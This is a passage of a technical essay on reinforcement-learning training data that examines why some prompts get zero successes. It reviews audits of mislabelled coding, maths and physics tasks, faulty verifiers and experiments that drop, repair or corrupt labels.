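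Inactive labels are harmless only when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, as GRPO does and PPO does not. Chen and colleagues propose a training method that gives extra weight to zero-success groups and lowers the probability of every answer in them. This may help when the problem is hard and the sampled answers are wrong, but it makes correct answers less likely when the problem is mislabelled.

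### How the four explanations differ

The four explanations for a row of eight zeros lead to different expectations about what happens next:

| Explanation | More samples | A stronger model | Agreement among the failed answers | Agreement among informed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, with an inactive label | Still no successes | Still fails | High if the model can solve the problem; low if the question is garbled | They agree with each other and reject the reference or the tests |
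| Contested | Few successes if the model firmly takes the other side, more if its answers vary | No consistent change | Often high, on the other side | They remain divided after hearing each other's reasons |
| Misconception | Very few successes | May succeed, or may share the error | High, on one wrong answer | They accept the reference |
| Merely hard | Successes appear at the rate p | Succeeds more often | Usually low | They accept the reference, though checking it may take an expert |

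These are tendencies derived from the definitions, and each has exceptions. For example, a model can give the same wrong answer many times to a hard problem with an obvious trap, and a problem that needs more tokens than the limit allows looks like a mislabelled one until someone raises the limit.

More samples are useful mainly for recognising problems that are hard but solvable, because a success on a sound item shows that the model can solve it. A lack of successes is much less informative, because a mislabelled item, an item that triggers a firm misconception and a problem with a pass rate of one in 10,000 will usually all still score zero after 64 rollouts.

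Failed answers that differ widely suggest a hard problem or an unclear question. When nearly all of them agree, either the model has probably learned something false or the reference answer is wrong, and the rollouts alone don't show which. If a stronger model reaches the reference answer, the first model probably has a misconception. If the stronger model instead gives the same answer as the first, that is only weak evidence against the reference, since models trained on similar text may share an error.

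People can break the tie, but a simple vote isn't enough because annotators also make mistakes. *VariErr NLI* (2024) addresses this problem for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. It collected several labels for each item, and an explanation for each label, to separate mistakes from reasonable differences of interpretation. A prompt is contested only if annotators still disagree once such mistakes are excluded. If one of two annotators misread the question, the prompt may still have a good answer.

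### The same pattern in supervised learning

Researchers suspected that examples a model can't learn are often mislabelled before GRPO existed. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, studied this in supervised learning, where a model trains directly on the labels. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large to classify text and recorded the probability it gave to each example's label after every pass through the data. They called the average of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. They called examples with low values of both "hard-to-learn", because the model gave their labels a low probability throughout training. These examples are the closest counterpart to a prompt that stays at zero successes.

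To test whether such examples were mislabelled, the researchers flipped 1 percent of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of two-option commonsense questions, choosing examples that had been easy for the model. The model's confidence on those examples dropped after retraining. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to spot flipped labels from confidence alone and ran it on the original data. Two of them relabelled a sample without seeing the existing labels. They judged 67 percent of the flagged WinoGrande examples to be mislabelled or ambiguous, against 13 percent of the unflagged ones. On SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, the figures were 76 and 4 percent. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) found the same association with a different measure of difficulty.

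The hard examples were still worth training on. A model trained only on the hardest-to-learn third of WinoGrande scored 87.2 percent on a related test from another source, compared with 85.6 percent for a random third and 86.0 percent for the full dataset. It did slightly worse than the full dataset on WinoGrande's own validation questions. This result doesn't transfer directly to GRPO, because in supervised learning every label affects the model, including one it would never have guessed. Training on a hard example can therefore improve the model, or harm it if the label is wrong. In GRPO, a prompt on which every rollout fails has neither effect.

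Swayamdipta and colleagues also compared the model's confidence with the labels that several people had given to the same SNLI examples. The annotators often disagreed on examples where the model's confidence was low. Low confidence therefore didn't separate mislabelled examples from contested ones. The relabelling had also counted mislabelled and ambiguous examples together.

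## Audits of unsolved tasks

To tell mislabelled prompts from ambiguous and hard ones, someone has to read the prompt, work out an answer and compare it with what the verifier accepts. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly for programming tasks that models had failed. They found three kinds of defect, and each needs a different fix.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-grade answers to benchmark questions. They give an example of a wrong answer key from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions written by experts. The question asks for the ratio of two nonnegative quantities, but the key gives −√2. Whoever wrote the key used the right formula but made an arithmetic error in the last step, which should give 2 − √2.

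A faulty verifier rejects correct answers even though the answer key is right. In another example from the same study, a question asks for the tension in a rope. The model answered P/(3√6), where P is a weight. The answer key gives √6P/18, which is equal, but the grading program gave the model's answer no credit.

An underspecified task leaves open a choice between several reasonable options, but its tests accept only one of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram-drawing tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation. That name does not appear in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

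Underspecified tasks resemble contested items, because in both cases the label marks one answer as correct when a sensible person could have given another. Adding a sentence to the prompt can fix an underspecified task, but it wouldn't settle a contested item, because people who disagree about one already understand the question.

### The SWE-Gym audit

Zhang and colleagues did the most detailed of these audits, on SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 programming tasks. Each task starts from a GitHub issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a feature. The model receives the issue and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a patch, or set of edits. The patch earns a reward only if it passes hidden tests, which the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-Gym's makers had checked only that the developers' fix passed these tests and the unfixed code failed them. That check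 proves that at least one patch can earn the reward, but other correct patches may still fail the tests.

After removing duplicates and unusable tasks, the researchers had two families of models judge the tests: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, each with its company's coding agent. The audit went as follows:

1. Both families rated every assertion, or single check within a test, that a fix had to turn from failing to passing. They saw the issue, the tests, the developers' fix and the surrounding code. They did not see how often any model had solved the task, so a low pass rate could not influence them.
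2. If either family suspected that an assertion would reject some correct patch, each family wrote a "witness". This is a patch that does what the issue asks but differs from the developers' fix in the suspect detail.
3. The families ran the tests on their witnesses. A task counted as flawed only if the suspect assertion rejected a witness that the family behind it considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
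4. For 374 tasks, mostly ones where the ratings disagreed or were unsure, the families also reviewed each other's witnesses and debated them. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55 percent) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. Details that a programmer could infer from the existing code, such as a naming convention, didn't count as flaws. In about half of the flawed tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the issue hadn't asked for. Tests that required functions the issue hadn't named, exact wording, or arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth. Nearly all of the 1,091 tasks are underspecified, since the developers' own fix was usually a fair response to the issue.

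To measure difficulty, the researchers sampled eight rollouts per task from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters. In a sample of 512 tasks, 57 of the 77 that the model never solved were flawed (74 percent), compared with 85 of the 435 that it sometimes solved (20 percent). These counts leave out flawed tasks that the researchers managed to repair. The gap remains under other ways of counting:

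| What counts as flawed, or which tasks | Never solved | Sometimes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main count | 74% | 20% |
| Including tasks repaired later | 83% | 28% |
| Only verdicts that both families confirmed | 68% | 13% |
| Tasks with one test for the fix | 62% | 12% |
| Tasks with four or more tests for the fix | 83% | 32% |
| Human labels, larger pool of tasks | 61% | 21% |

The rows on the number of tests show that the gap is about as large among tasks with a single test. This matters because a task with many tests is both harder to pass and more likely to contain a bad test, which could link failure to flaws even if the flaws did no harm.

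The human labels in the last row come from *PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026), whose annotators marked tasks where the developers' change did not match the issue. The annotators judged each task as a whole, so their labels need not agree exactly with the audit's. The audit found a flaw in 82 percent of the tasks they had marked for tests or patches that went beyond the issue, and in 37 percent of the others. Agreement was weaker among the tasks the model sometimes solved, where the figures were 46 and 25 percent.

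Running the tests shows that an assertion depends on a particular detail, but someone still has to judge whether a different choice would have been reasonable. In most cases, only the family that wrote the witness made that judgment. Two of the study's authors therefore checked a sample of assertions without AI help and without seeing the verdicts. Both thought that the issue and the code left the detail open for 33 of 45 suspect assertions, including all eight from never-solved tasks and 25 of 37 from tasks that the model sometimes solved. Among 30 assertions from tasks that had passed the audit, one author thought the detail was left open in three and the other in one.

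Eight assertions is a small sample. Even if only 69 percent of the verdicts on never-solved tasks were right, there would be a 5 percent chance of confirming all eight. Still, the check suggests that the models were too strict mainly with tasks that can be solved. If about two thirds of the verdicts on those tasks hold, the 20 percent falls to around 13 percent, close to the figure for verdicts that both families confirmed. The contrast with never-solved tasks would then be larger.

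Tasks the model failed in all of its first eight attempts got 16 more, each with a larger budget. Of the tasks still unsolved after that, 79 percent were flawed, compared with 34 percent of those solved in the extra attempts and 18 percent of those solved at least once in the first eight. Some of the late successes probably came from a rollout that happened to match a detail missing from the issue.

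### A flawed task and a repaired one

One of the never-solved tasks comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code without using the real ones. The issue asks for the function that lists accounts to return its results a page at a time. A hidden test requires the same of a second function, which the issue never mentions. Both families' witnesses changed only the first function and failed. When the researchers later used this task in training, 30 of 40 rollouts failed only the test of the second function, so at least three quarters of the rollouts did what the issue asked.

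According to the issue in another Moto task, getmoto/moto-4846, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise a ResourceNotFoundException, as it does on Amazon's service, but Moto raises no error. The hidden test also checks the text of the error message, which the issue doesn't give. The model failed all eight attempts at this task. After the researchers added one sentence to the prompt stating the required message and left the test unchanged, the model solved it in seven of eight attempts.

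Repairs like this are strong evidence because they change only the suspected cause of the failure. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1. The average did not change on 92 unrepaired tasks that the researchers measured again, so luck in the first measurement can't explain the rise. However, hints may explain part of it. A task from the data-management tool DVC also went from zero successes to seven, but the added sentence had to name the function that the test calls, which also told the model where to make its fix.

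Most flawed tasks could not be repaired this way. The researchers attempted 588 repairs, and 184 passed their checks. Some tests depended on private names inside the developers' code, and in other cases stating the missing requirement would have given away the solution.

The two families still disagreed at the end in 128 of the 1,091 verdicts. One of these tasks comes from MONAI, a medical imaging library. The issue is about a function that adds an unwanted dimension to arrays that have none, but it illustrates the underlying cause with a plain integer. The hidden test also calls the function on an integer. One family judged the test too strict because the issue covers only arrays, while the other concluded that a fix that ignores integers would leave the stated cause in place. Both had read the same issue and code, so the disagreement is closer to a difference in interpretation than to a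 careless omission.

### How much depends on the dataset

Some of the 74 percent reflects how common flaws are in SWE-Gym. The 512 tasks came from a pool of 1,413 that the model failed at least once. The model never solved about 54 percent of the pool, and 71 percent of those tasks were flawed, compared with 18 percent of the rest. Almost half of the whole pool was therefore flawed, even though the researchers had already removed tasks with vague issues or fixes known to be defective.

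These figures imply that the model never solved about 82 percent of the flawed tasks and 29 percent of the others, so a flawed task was about 2.8 times as likely to stay unsolved. If the same ratio held in a cleaner dataset where only 5 percent of tasks were flawed, about 13 percent of the unsolved tasks would be flawed, and deleting all the unsolved tasks would mostly remove sound ones. Even in SWE-Gym, deleting the roughly 760 unsolved tasks in the pool would discard about 220 that had no such flaw or needed only an extra sentence.

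All these pass rates also come from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and the flawed share would probably be higher among a stronger model's failures.

Checking the tasks directly is fairly cheap. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in model use. A single rating from one model family, made without running any code, agreed with the final verdict on 91 percent of tasks for Claude and 95 percent for GPT. The ratings also help identify flawed tasks that a model sometimes solves, which remain after a filter that removes only tasks the model never solves. In a later comparison, models trained on the audited tasks did better than models trained on the originals.

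### Benchmarks that experts had already checked

SWE-bench Verified is a test set built from GitHub in much the same way as SWE-Gym, but with more care. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. If SWE-Gym's flaws came only from hasty construction, SWE-bench Verified should have few of them.

Wang and colleagues read all 500 tasks and the discussions around them, and found a mismatch between the issue and the developers' change in 68 (13.6 percent). They then looked up the results of 131 coding agents on the public leaderboard. Of the 34 tasks that no agent had solved, 14 (41 percent) had a mismatch, compared with 5.7 percent of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. The number of unsolved tasks is small, but a failure shared by 131 agents is harder to attribute to one model's weaknesses than a failure by a single 9-billion-parameter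 model. The annotators found no mismatch in the other 20 unsolved tasks, so those may just be hard.

OpenAI took a different sample from the same benchmark: the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every task that any of them had questioned. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent:

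| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check functions that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

The get_annotation task belongs in the first row. A task from SymPy, an algebra library, is an example for the second. The developers' change fixed three problems in one function, but the task description covers only one of them, while the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

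OpenAI's sample includes tasks that o3 solved in some of the 64 runs, so it is broader than a set of zero-success prompts. There was no matching review of the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't measure how much more common flaws are among failures.

The two audits also used different definitions of a flaw. Wang and colleagues generally treated a vague issue as incomplete only if one of the project's maintainers had asked for the missing information. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject a working solution. They found about 82 flawed tasks among 138, more than Wang and colleagues found in all 500. Careful reviewers of the same benchmark can thus reach severalfold different estimates of the share of mislabelled items, though both audits found many among the tasks that agents fail.

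OpenAI's review also suggests that a prompt a weaker model never solves may be flawed, rather than just hard, even if a stronger model solves it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning included the fact that the real project had added this parameter in a later version. The task was still underspecified, and the model passed because it had seen the project's documentation in training.

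OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents with access to the code investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent.

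This audit selected tasks because they looked suspect, not by pass rate, so it provides little evidence of how flaws vary with difficulty. It also counts some flaws that would make a task easier. The engineers named tests that check too little, and so let incomplete fixes pass, as the most common problem for 9.4 percent of the benchmark. A task with only this flaw is unlikely to be a zero-success prompt. However, the human reviewers found more broken tasks than the agents did, which is some evidence that AI judges don't simply exaggerate the number of flaws.

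Benchmarks are an imperfect stand-in for training data, which developers usually check less carefully. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba examined training-style tasks from SWE-rebench, another collection from GitHub. The team built a language-model judge that explored each task's code and ran commands to decide whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. It also grouped the tasks by how often one of its own models solved them. Low-quality tasks were much more common in the never-solved group, while high-quality tasks dominated the groups with high pass rates. Some instructions were only a few words long or pointed to a private chat, and some tests expected output that contained the original developers' typing errors.

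This supports the SWE-Gym result with a different model and a different judge, though again on Python-style tasks from GitHub and without an exact figure for each group. The judge was also imperfect. On a set of tasks labelled by people, its best version had a precision of 76 percent and a recall of 87 percent when deciding whether tests matched the instructions. (Precision is the share of a judge's positive labels that are right, and recall is the share of true positives it finds.)

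### Correct maths answers marked wrong

Maths problems usually have one correct answer, so tests that enforce an arbitrary choice are less of a concern than verifiers that fail to recognise the answer when it is written in a different form. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each of the over 250,000 maths problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified training set four times. A widely used rule-based verifier rejected about 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two larger language models then compared each rejected answer with the reference. Both models judged 38.5 percent of the rejected answers to be correct.

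Xu and colleagues read 200 of these answers themselves and agreed with the two models on all but one. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as writing a range as an interval instead of an inequality. In one source, a collection of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejected answers were correct. The method is designed to detect faulty verifiers and would miss most wrong reference answers, because the two models treated the reference answer as correct. They nevertheless came across three questions whose reference answer was wrong.

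These errors also make solvable prompts look like zero-success prompts. Early in a GRPO run on difficult problems from this dataset, the rule-based verifier found no correct rollout for about 50 percent of prompts, while the language models found none for 35 percent. So roughly three in ten of the groups that the rule-based verifier marked all wrong had at least one correct rollout among the eight. Dropping these prompts as too hard would have discarded problems the model could already solve. The gap narrowed later in training.

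When a verifier rejects correct answers, its errors cluster by prompt. If the reference answer is in a form that the verifier can't parse, it rejects every correct rollout for that prompt. Random errors would hardly ever make a group of correct answers look all wrong. With a 10 percent error rate, the chance of rejecting all eight correct rollouts would be one in 100 million. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on the eight rollouts of a group, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean that they always occur together. Gupta and Joshi caution that the shared difficulty of the prompt may explain part of this correlation.

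The survey also cites a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. If other verifiers behave similarly, the prompts that look hardest also have the least reliable grades.

It is still unclear how many unsolved maths problems have a wrong answer key. No one seems to have published an audit that checked by hand the reference answers for a sample of training problems with a zero pass rate. In the closest work, *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) looked for sound problems that small models can't solve. To avoid verifier errors, they drew problems with whole-number answers from two common training sets and removed multiple-choice questions. They then selected problems that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed 16 times and gave a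 random portion of them to two much stronger models, with two attempts each. They kept a problem only if at least one of the stronger models reached the reference answer.

This procedure can't measure the error rate of the answer keys, because it discards both problems with wrong keys and sound problems that both stronger models failed. But it does show that training sets contain some sound problems with extremely low pass rates. Eleven small models each attempted every final candidate 1,024 times, and 41 problems remained unsolved. Wrong keys are an unlikely explanation, because a stronger model had independently reached the reference answer to each of these problems.

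Answer keys can be unreliable even when specialists write and review them. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult, unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mathematicians reviewed each problem, and second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people examined the flagged problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the total as 350 problems, with errors in 42 percent. Epoch AI reviewed the whole benchmark, so this rate is not specific to the problems that models failed. Ordinary training problems are much easier to check, so their keys may be more reliable.

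### Physics questions that a strong model failed

Physicists have done by hand what is missing for maths. Ansari and colleagues collected 250 questions from four physics benchmarks on which the graders had rejected every answer by GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading OpenAI model. Physics doctoral students examined the question, the reference answer and one of the model's responses. They decided whether the fault lay with the benchmark, the grader or the model:

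| Benchmark | Attempts, all rejected | Questions | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 5 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 5 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 1 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 1 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| All | | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

The 154 questions from PHYBench and HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam) are the closest match to zero-success prompts. The model had failed each one five times, and the reviewers found the model at fault on only 11, or 7 percent. The benchmark-error category includes wrong answer keys and questions that omit necessary information. For example, one multiple-choice question from PRISM-Physics asks how long an electron takes to reach a detector without giving a distance or a speed.

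The type of error depended heavily on how each benchmark graded answers. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics use fixed rules to compare formulas, and grader errors caused most of their rejections. UGPhysics adds a language model as a second judge, and grader errors accounted for only three of its 22 rejected questions. On HLE-Physics, nearly all the errors were in the questions and answer keys. Two datasets with the same share of unsolved prompts could therefore need quite different repairs.

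Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and disagreed about the cause for 56, which a third review then settled. In 34 of these disagreements, one person blamed the benchmark and the other the grader, so both thought the model was right or the question defective. In the other 22, one of the two blamed the model. Even if all 22 were model errors, there would be at most 34 model errors among the 250 questions, or about 14 percent. The reviewers also saw an AI-written preliminary review of each question, which may have influenced both of them in the same direction.

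Model errors account for a small share of the unsolved questions partly because GPT-5.6-Sol is a capable model. For a model with a few billion parameters, a much larger share would be merely hard.

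## Training experiments that drop, keep or corrupt unsolved items

Zhang and colleagues found no clear gain from dropping the tasks a model never solved in SWE-Gym, a set of programming tasks they had audited, although dropping such tasks should improve training if most of them are flawed. Scores rose when they replaced flawed tasks at every level of difficulty, including the ones the model sometimes solved. Experiments with deliberately planted label errors help explain these results.

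### Filtered tasks against audited tasks

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, the model whose failures they had used to measure difficulty, on four sets of 512 tasks:

- The original set was a sample of SWE-Gym. The model had never solved 77 of its tasks in eight attempts and had sometimes solved the other 435.
- The filtered set replaced those 77 tasks with more that the model sometimes solved.
- The audited set had the same mix of difficulty as the original but contained only tasks that had passed the audit, 42 of them after a repair to the task description.
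- The hardened set added new tests to the audited one, to catch wrong patches that the old tests accepted.

Each run took 80 training steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task. The researchers trained on each set with three random seeds, then tested the models on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 638 from SWE-bench Pro. None of the test tasks came from a code repository used in training.

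| Training set | Verified | Pro | Average gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Filtered | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Hardened | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

The filter had a smaller share of tasks to remove in this experiment than it would in practice. Never-solved tasks made up 15 percent of the original set but 54 percent of the pool that set was drawn from. A run on the raw pool would spend about half its rollouts on these tasks, so dropping them would save far more computing time.

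### Why the filter changed so little

The three runs on the original set produced 3,840 groups, of which 2,365 carried a gradient. The 57 flawed tasks that the model had never solved accounted for 11.1 percent of all groups but only 0.9 percent of those that carried a gradient.

The 85 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 16.6 percent of the tasks and supplied 19.5 percent of the gradient-carrying groups. Filtering out never-solved tasks removes 40 percent of the flawed tasks but only 4 percent of the gradient-carrying groups on flawed tasks. In the filtered runs, the share of all-wrong groups fell from 20.7 to 8.3 percent, but sometimes-solved flawed tasks still supplied 19.9 percent of the gradient-carrying groups. Twelve of the 77 replacement tasks were also flawed.

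One of these tasks comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. Its function read_json accepted JSON data typed directly into the call, and the issue is a request for a warning to discourage this. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test passes only if the warning has the exact text that the pandas developers later chose. All eight rollouts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the developers' sentence and passed, while four others failed only because they worded it differently.

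The study used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each passing rollout had an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one had −0.25. The update therefore made the official sentence more likely and made four patches that did what the issue asked less likely. The model had probably seen the sentence in its training text, in which case the reward was for recalling the sentence rather than for fixing pandas. Over six visits to this task in two of the runs, eight rollouts earned the reward and 15 others failed only the wording test. When the researchers removed the check on the wording, 11 of those 15 passed.

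To see how common this was, they switched off the suspect checks on 20 flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved and re-ran the tests on rollouts that had scored zero, and 30% of those rollouts passed. Of the 49 groups on these tasks that produced a gradient, 26 contained at least one such rollout, so about half of the updates trained the model against a patch that only a flawed check had rejected.

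Even the few updates from never-solved flawed tasks can teach the model the wrong behavior. In the Moto task whose hidden test also covers a second function that the issue doesn't mention, one rollout in 40 earned the reward. It was the only one that changed the second function, so the model learned from this task to do more than the issue asked.

The audited set also differed from the original in its hard tasks. Its 77 never-solved tasks had tests that a reasonable fix could pass, and these tasks provided 6.9 percent of the gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6 percent for the original set's 77. These runs don't show whether the gain came from removing misleading rewards, adding hard tasks that the model could learn from, or both. Having more groups with mixed rewards can't alone explain the gain, because the filtered set had the most (70.8 percent, against 65.9 for the audited set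 and 61.6 for the original).

### How much three seeds can show

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the audited runs gained 5.1, 2.8 and 4.0 points, and the original runs gained 0.4, 2.3 and 1.5. Every audited run beat every original run, which would happen by luck one time in 20 if the choice of set made no difference. On either benchmark alone, the two groups of runs overlap. A standard 95 percent interval for the advantage of auditing, calculated from these six numbers, is about 0.2 to 5 points, so an effect is likely but its size is very uncertain.

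The evidence against the filter is weaker. The three runs with the filtered set changed the score by about −2.0, +2.7 and +2.0 points. Without the first run, the filtered set's average would be +2.3, higher than the original set's +1.4. The same kind of interval runs from 4.8 points worse than the original set to 3.7 points better, so dropping never-solved tasks could help or harm by several points. The evidence that the filter leaves most of the active errors in place is much stronger, because it comes from counts over thousands of groups and hardly depends on the final scores.

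The gap between the training sets also appeared late in training. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the original runs averaged 52.5 percent at step 30 but fell to 48.0 percent by step 80, when the audited runs were at 53.0 and the filtered runs at 49.3. The scores in the table come from each run's best checkpoint on those 100 tasks, so they leave out most of the original runs' decline. A developer who trained for a fixed number of steps might lose more by using the original set.

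Training reward would have ranked the sets wrongly. It was highest on the filtered set, at 60.6 percent, because that set was easiest.

The hardened set dealt with the opposite error, wrong patches that pass. At least 26 percent of the distinct patches that passed the audited tasks were wrong, and the rate was substantial at every difficulty level, so a pass-rate filter couldn't have removed them either. The new tests caught about a quarter of these patches. Held-out scores did not change detectably, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so they measure this kind of improvement poorly.

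### Planted errors, reachable and unreachable

Real datasets contain many kinds of error at once. Yang and colleagues, who divide wrong labels into inactive and active ones, planted each kind separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems and corrupted between 10 and 90 percent of the reference answers. For inactive labels, they used strings that the model was unlikely ever to write. For active labels, they took a wrong answer from the model's own rollouts during training, so that the label would match something the model had just said. The table gives the average score on six maths benchmarks and on three tests of general and scientific reasoning:

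| Wrong labels | Sound items left | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | General, inactive | General, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 720 | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 560 | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 400 | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 240 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 80 | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

The untrained model scored 24.8 on maths and 27.7 on the general tests. At 90 percent, active labels left the model worse than before training, which inactive labels never did.

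Their theory gives a reason. With active labels, the right answer wins out in early training as long as the share of wrong labels stays below

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c is the average size of the advantages on correctly labelled prompts, and G_n is the same for wrongly labelled ones. The factor γ measures how much an update on a correctly labelled prompt also raises the probability of the right answer to a wrongly labelled one. An inactive label produces no advantages, so G_n is zero and the threshold becomes 1, which means that no share of such labels can turn the model towards wrong answers. The result assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label, so it does not cover misconceptions, where the wrong answer is initially more likely.

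The maths columns are too irregular to support fine comparisons. The gap between the two kinds of error falls from 6.3 points at 10 percent noise to 1.7 at 30 percent, and Yang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no measure of variation between runs. The general-reasoning columns are more regular, with a gap that grows from 4 points to 26. Larger gaps also appeared on other models at 50 percent noise. On Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, maths scores were 46.8 with inactive labels and 40.5 with active ones.

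### Why unreachable labels still cost accuracy

Maths scores fell by about eight points as the share of inactive labels rose from 10 to 50 percent, even though these labels give no gradient. The most likely cause is that the model had only 800 problems to train on, so more inactive labels left it with fewer to learn from.

Suppose 60 percent of the correctly labelled prompts give mixed rewards at some stage of training. One pass through 800 prompts then yields 480 groups with a gradient if every label is correct, but only 240 if half the labels are wrong and their prompts produce no gradient. Each update averages over half as many informative groups, which makes its direction about 1.4 times as noisy relative to the signal. The shortage also gets worse during training. As the model learns the 400 correctly labelled problems, more of them produce all-correct groups and stop contributing, and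 the problems that could have replaced them have wrong labels.

There may be a smaller effect as well, because Yang and colleagues kept a weak KL penalty, which also acts on silent groups.

A run with more data partly supports the shortage explanation. Training on 4,000 problems with half the labels inactive, which left 2,000 sound problems, gave a maths score of 40.5, compared with 36.1 for 400 sound problems. But a set of 800 with 720 sound problems gave 44.5. Either the share of silent groups in each batch matters as well as the number of sound problems, or the scores vary by several points from run to run.

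Correcting the labels could restore the lost problems, whereas dropping the inactive items would only save rollouts and make each batch more informative. Yang and colleagues propose Online Label Refinement, which replaces a stored answer during training when the model's most common answer to the prompt is taking up a growing share of the rollouts and matches the answer that has been most common over the training so far. With half the labels inactive, this raised the maths score from 36.1 to 44.9, about the level reached with 10 percent wrong labels. With half of them active, the score rose from 35.5 to 41.9.

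The method works because what the model learns from other prompts also improves its answers on wrongly labelled ones. The model's majority answer was right for more than 90 percent of the prompts selected for relabelling, but that figure comes from errors planted in problems the model could mostly solve. If the model had a misconception, its wrong answer could also win a growing and stable majority, and the method would then replace a correct label with that answer.

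The size of the gain is also doubtful because it depends on a threshold for how fast the majority must grow. The maths score with active labels was 41.9 at the chosen threshold of 0.05, but 35.4 at 0.025 and 36.8 at 0.075. Such a narrow peak suggests that the result either needs very precise tuning or came from a lucky run.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same group, presents gains for the method that match the first paper's to the decimal, so they don't amount to a replication. The report adds a case in which filtering made training less effective. A medical assistant was trained to respond with more empathy, with rewards based on written rubrics, some of them vague or poorly matched to the goal. The developers compared each item's reward in two successive passes and dropped the 28 percent of items whose reward had fallen or stayed the same. On an index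 where the untrained model scores 100, training on everything gave 104.6 and training on the filtered data gave 102.7, about 40 percent less improvement. In this case, items on which the model made no early progress were worth keeping on average, although some of the loss may come from training on less data.

### When every label is wrong

In 2025, several papers suggested that reinforcement learning barely needs correct labels. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) trained a model on answers that were supposedly all wrong and came within 5 percent of the accuracy reached with correct ones. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* re-examined that dataset and found that eight of 20 sampled "wrong" answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the checking software had missed that two expressions were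 equal. Removing such cases with language models and manual checks eliminated 16.4 percent of the items and left 12,769 whose answers were wrong.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored lower when trained on the cleaned-up wrong answers than when trained on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME problems and 8.5 on AMC problems (AIME and AMC are American math competitions). The model trained on wrong answers did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. A model can gain on a benchmark just by learning the expected format, so an improvement over the starting model is no evidence that the labels were sound.

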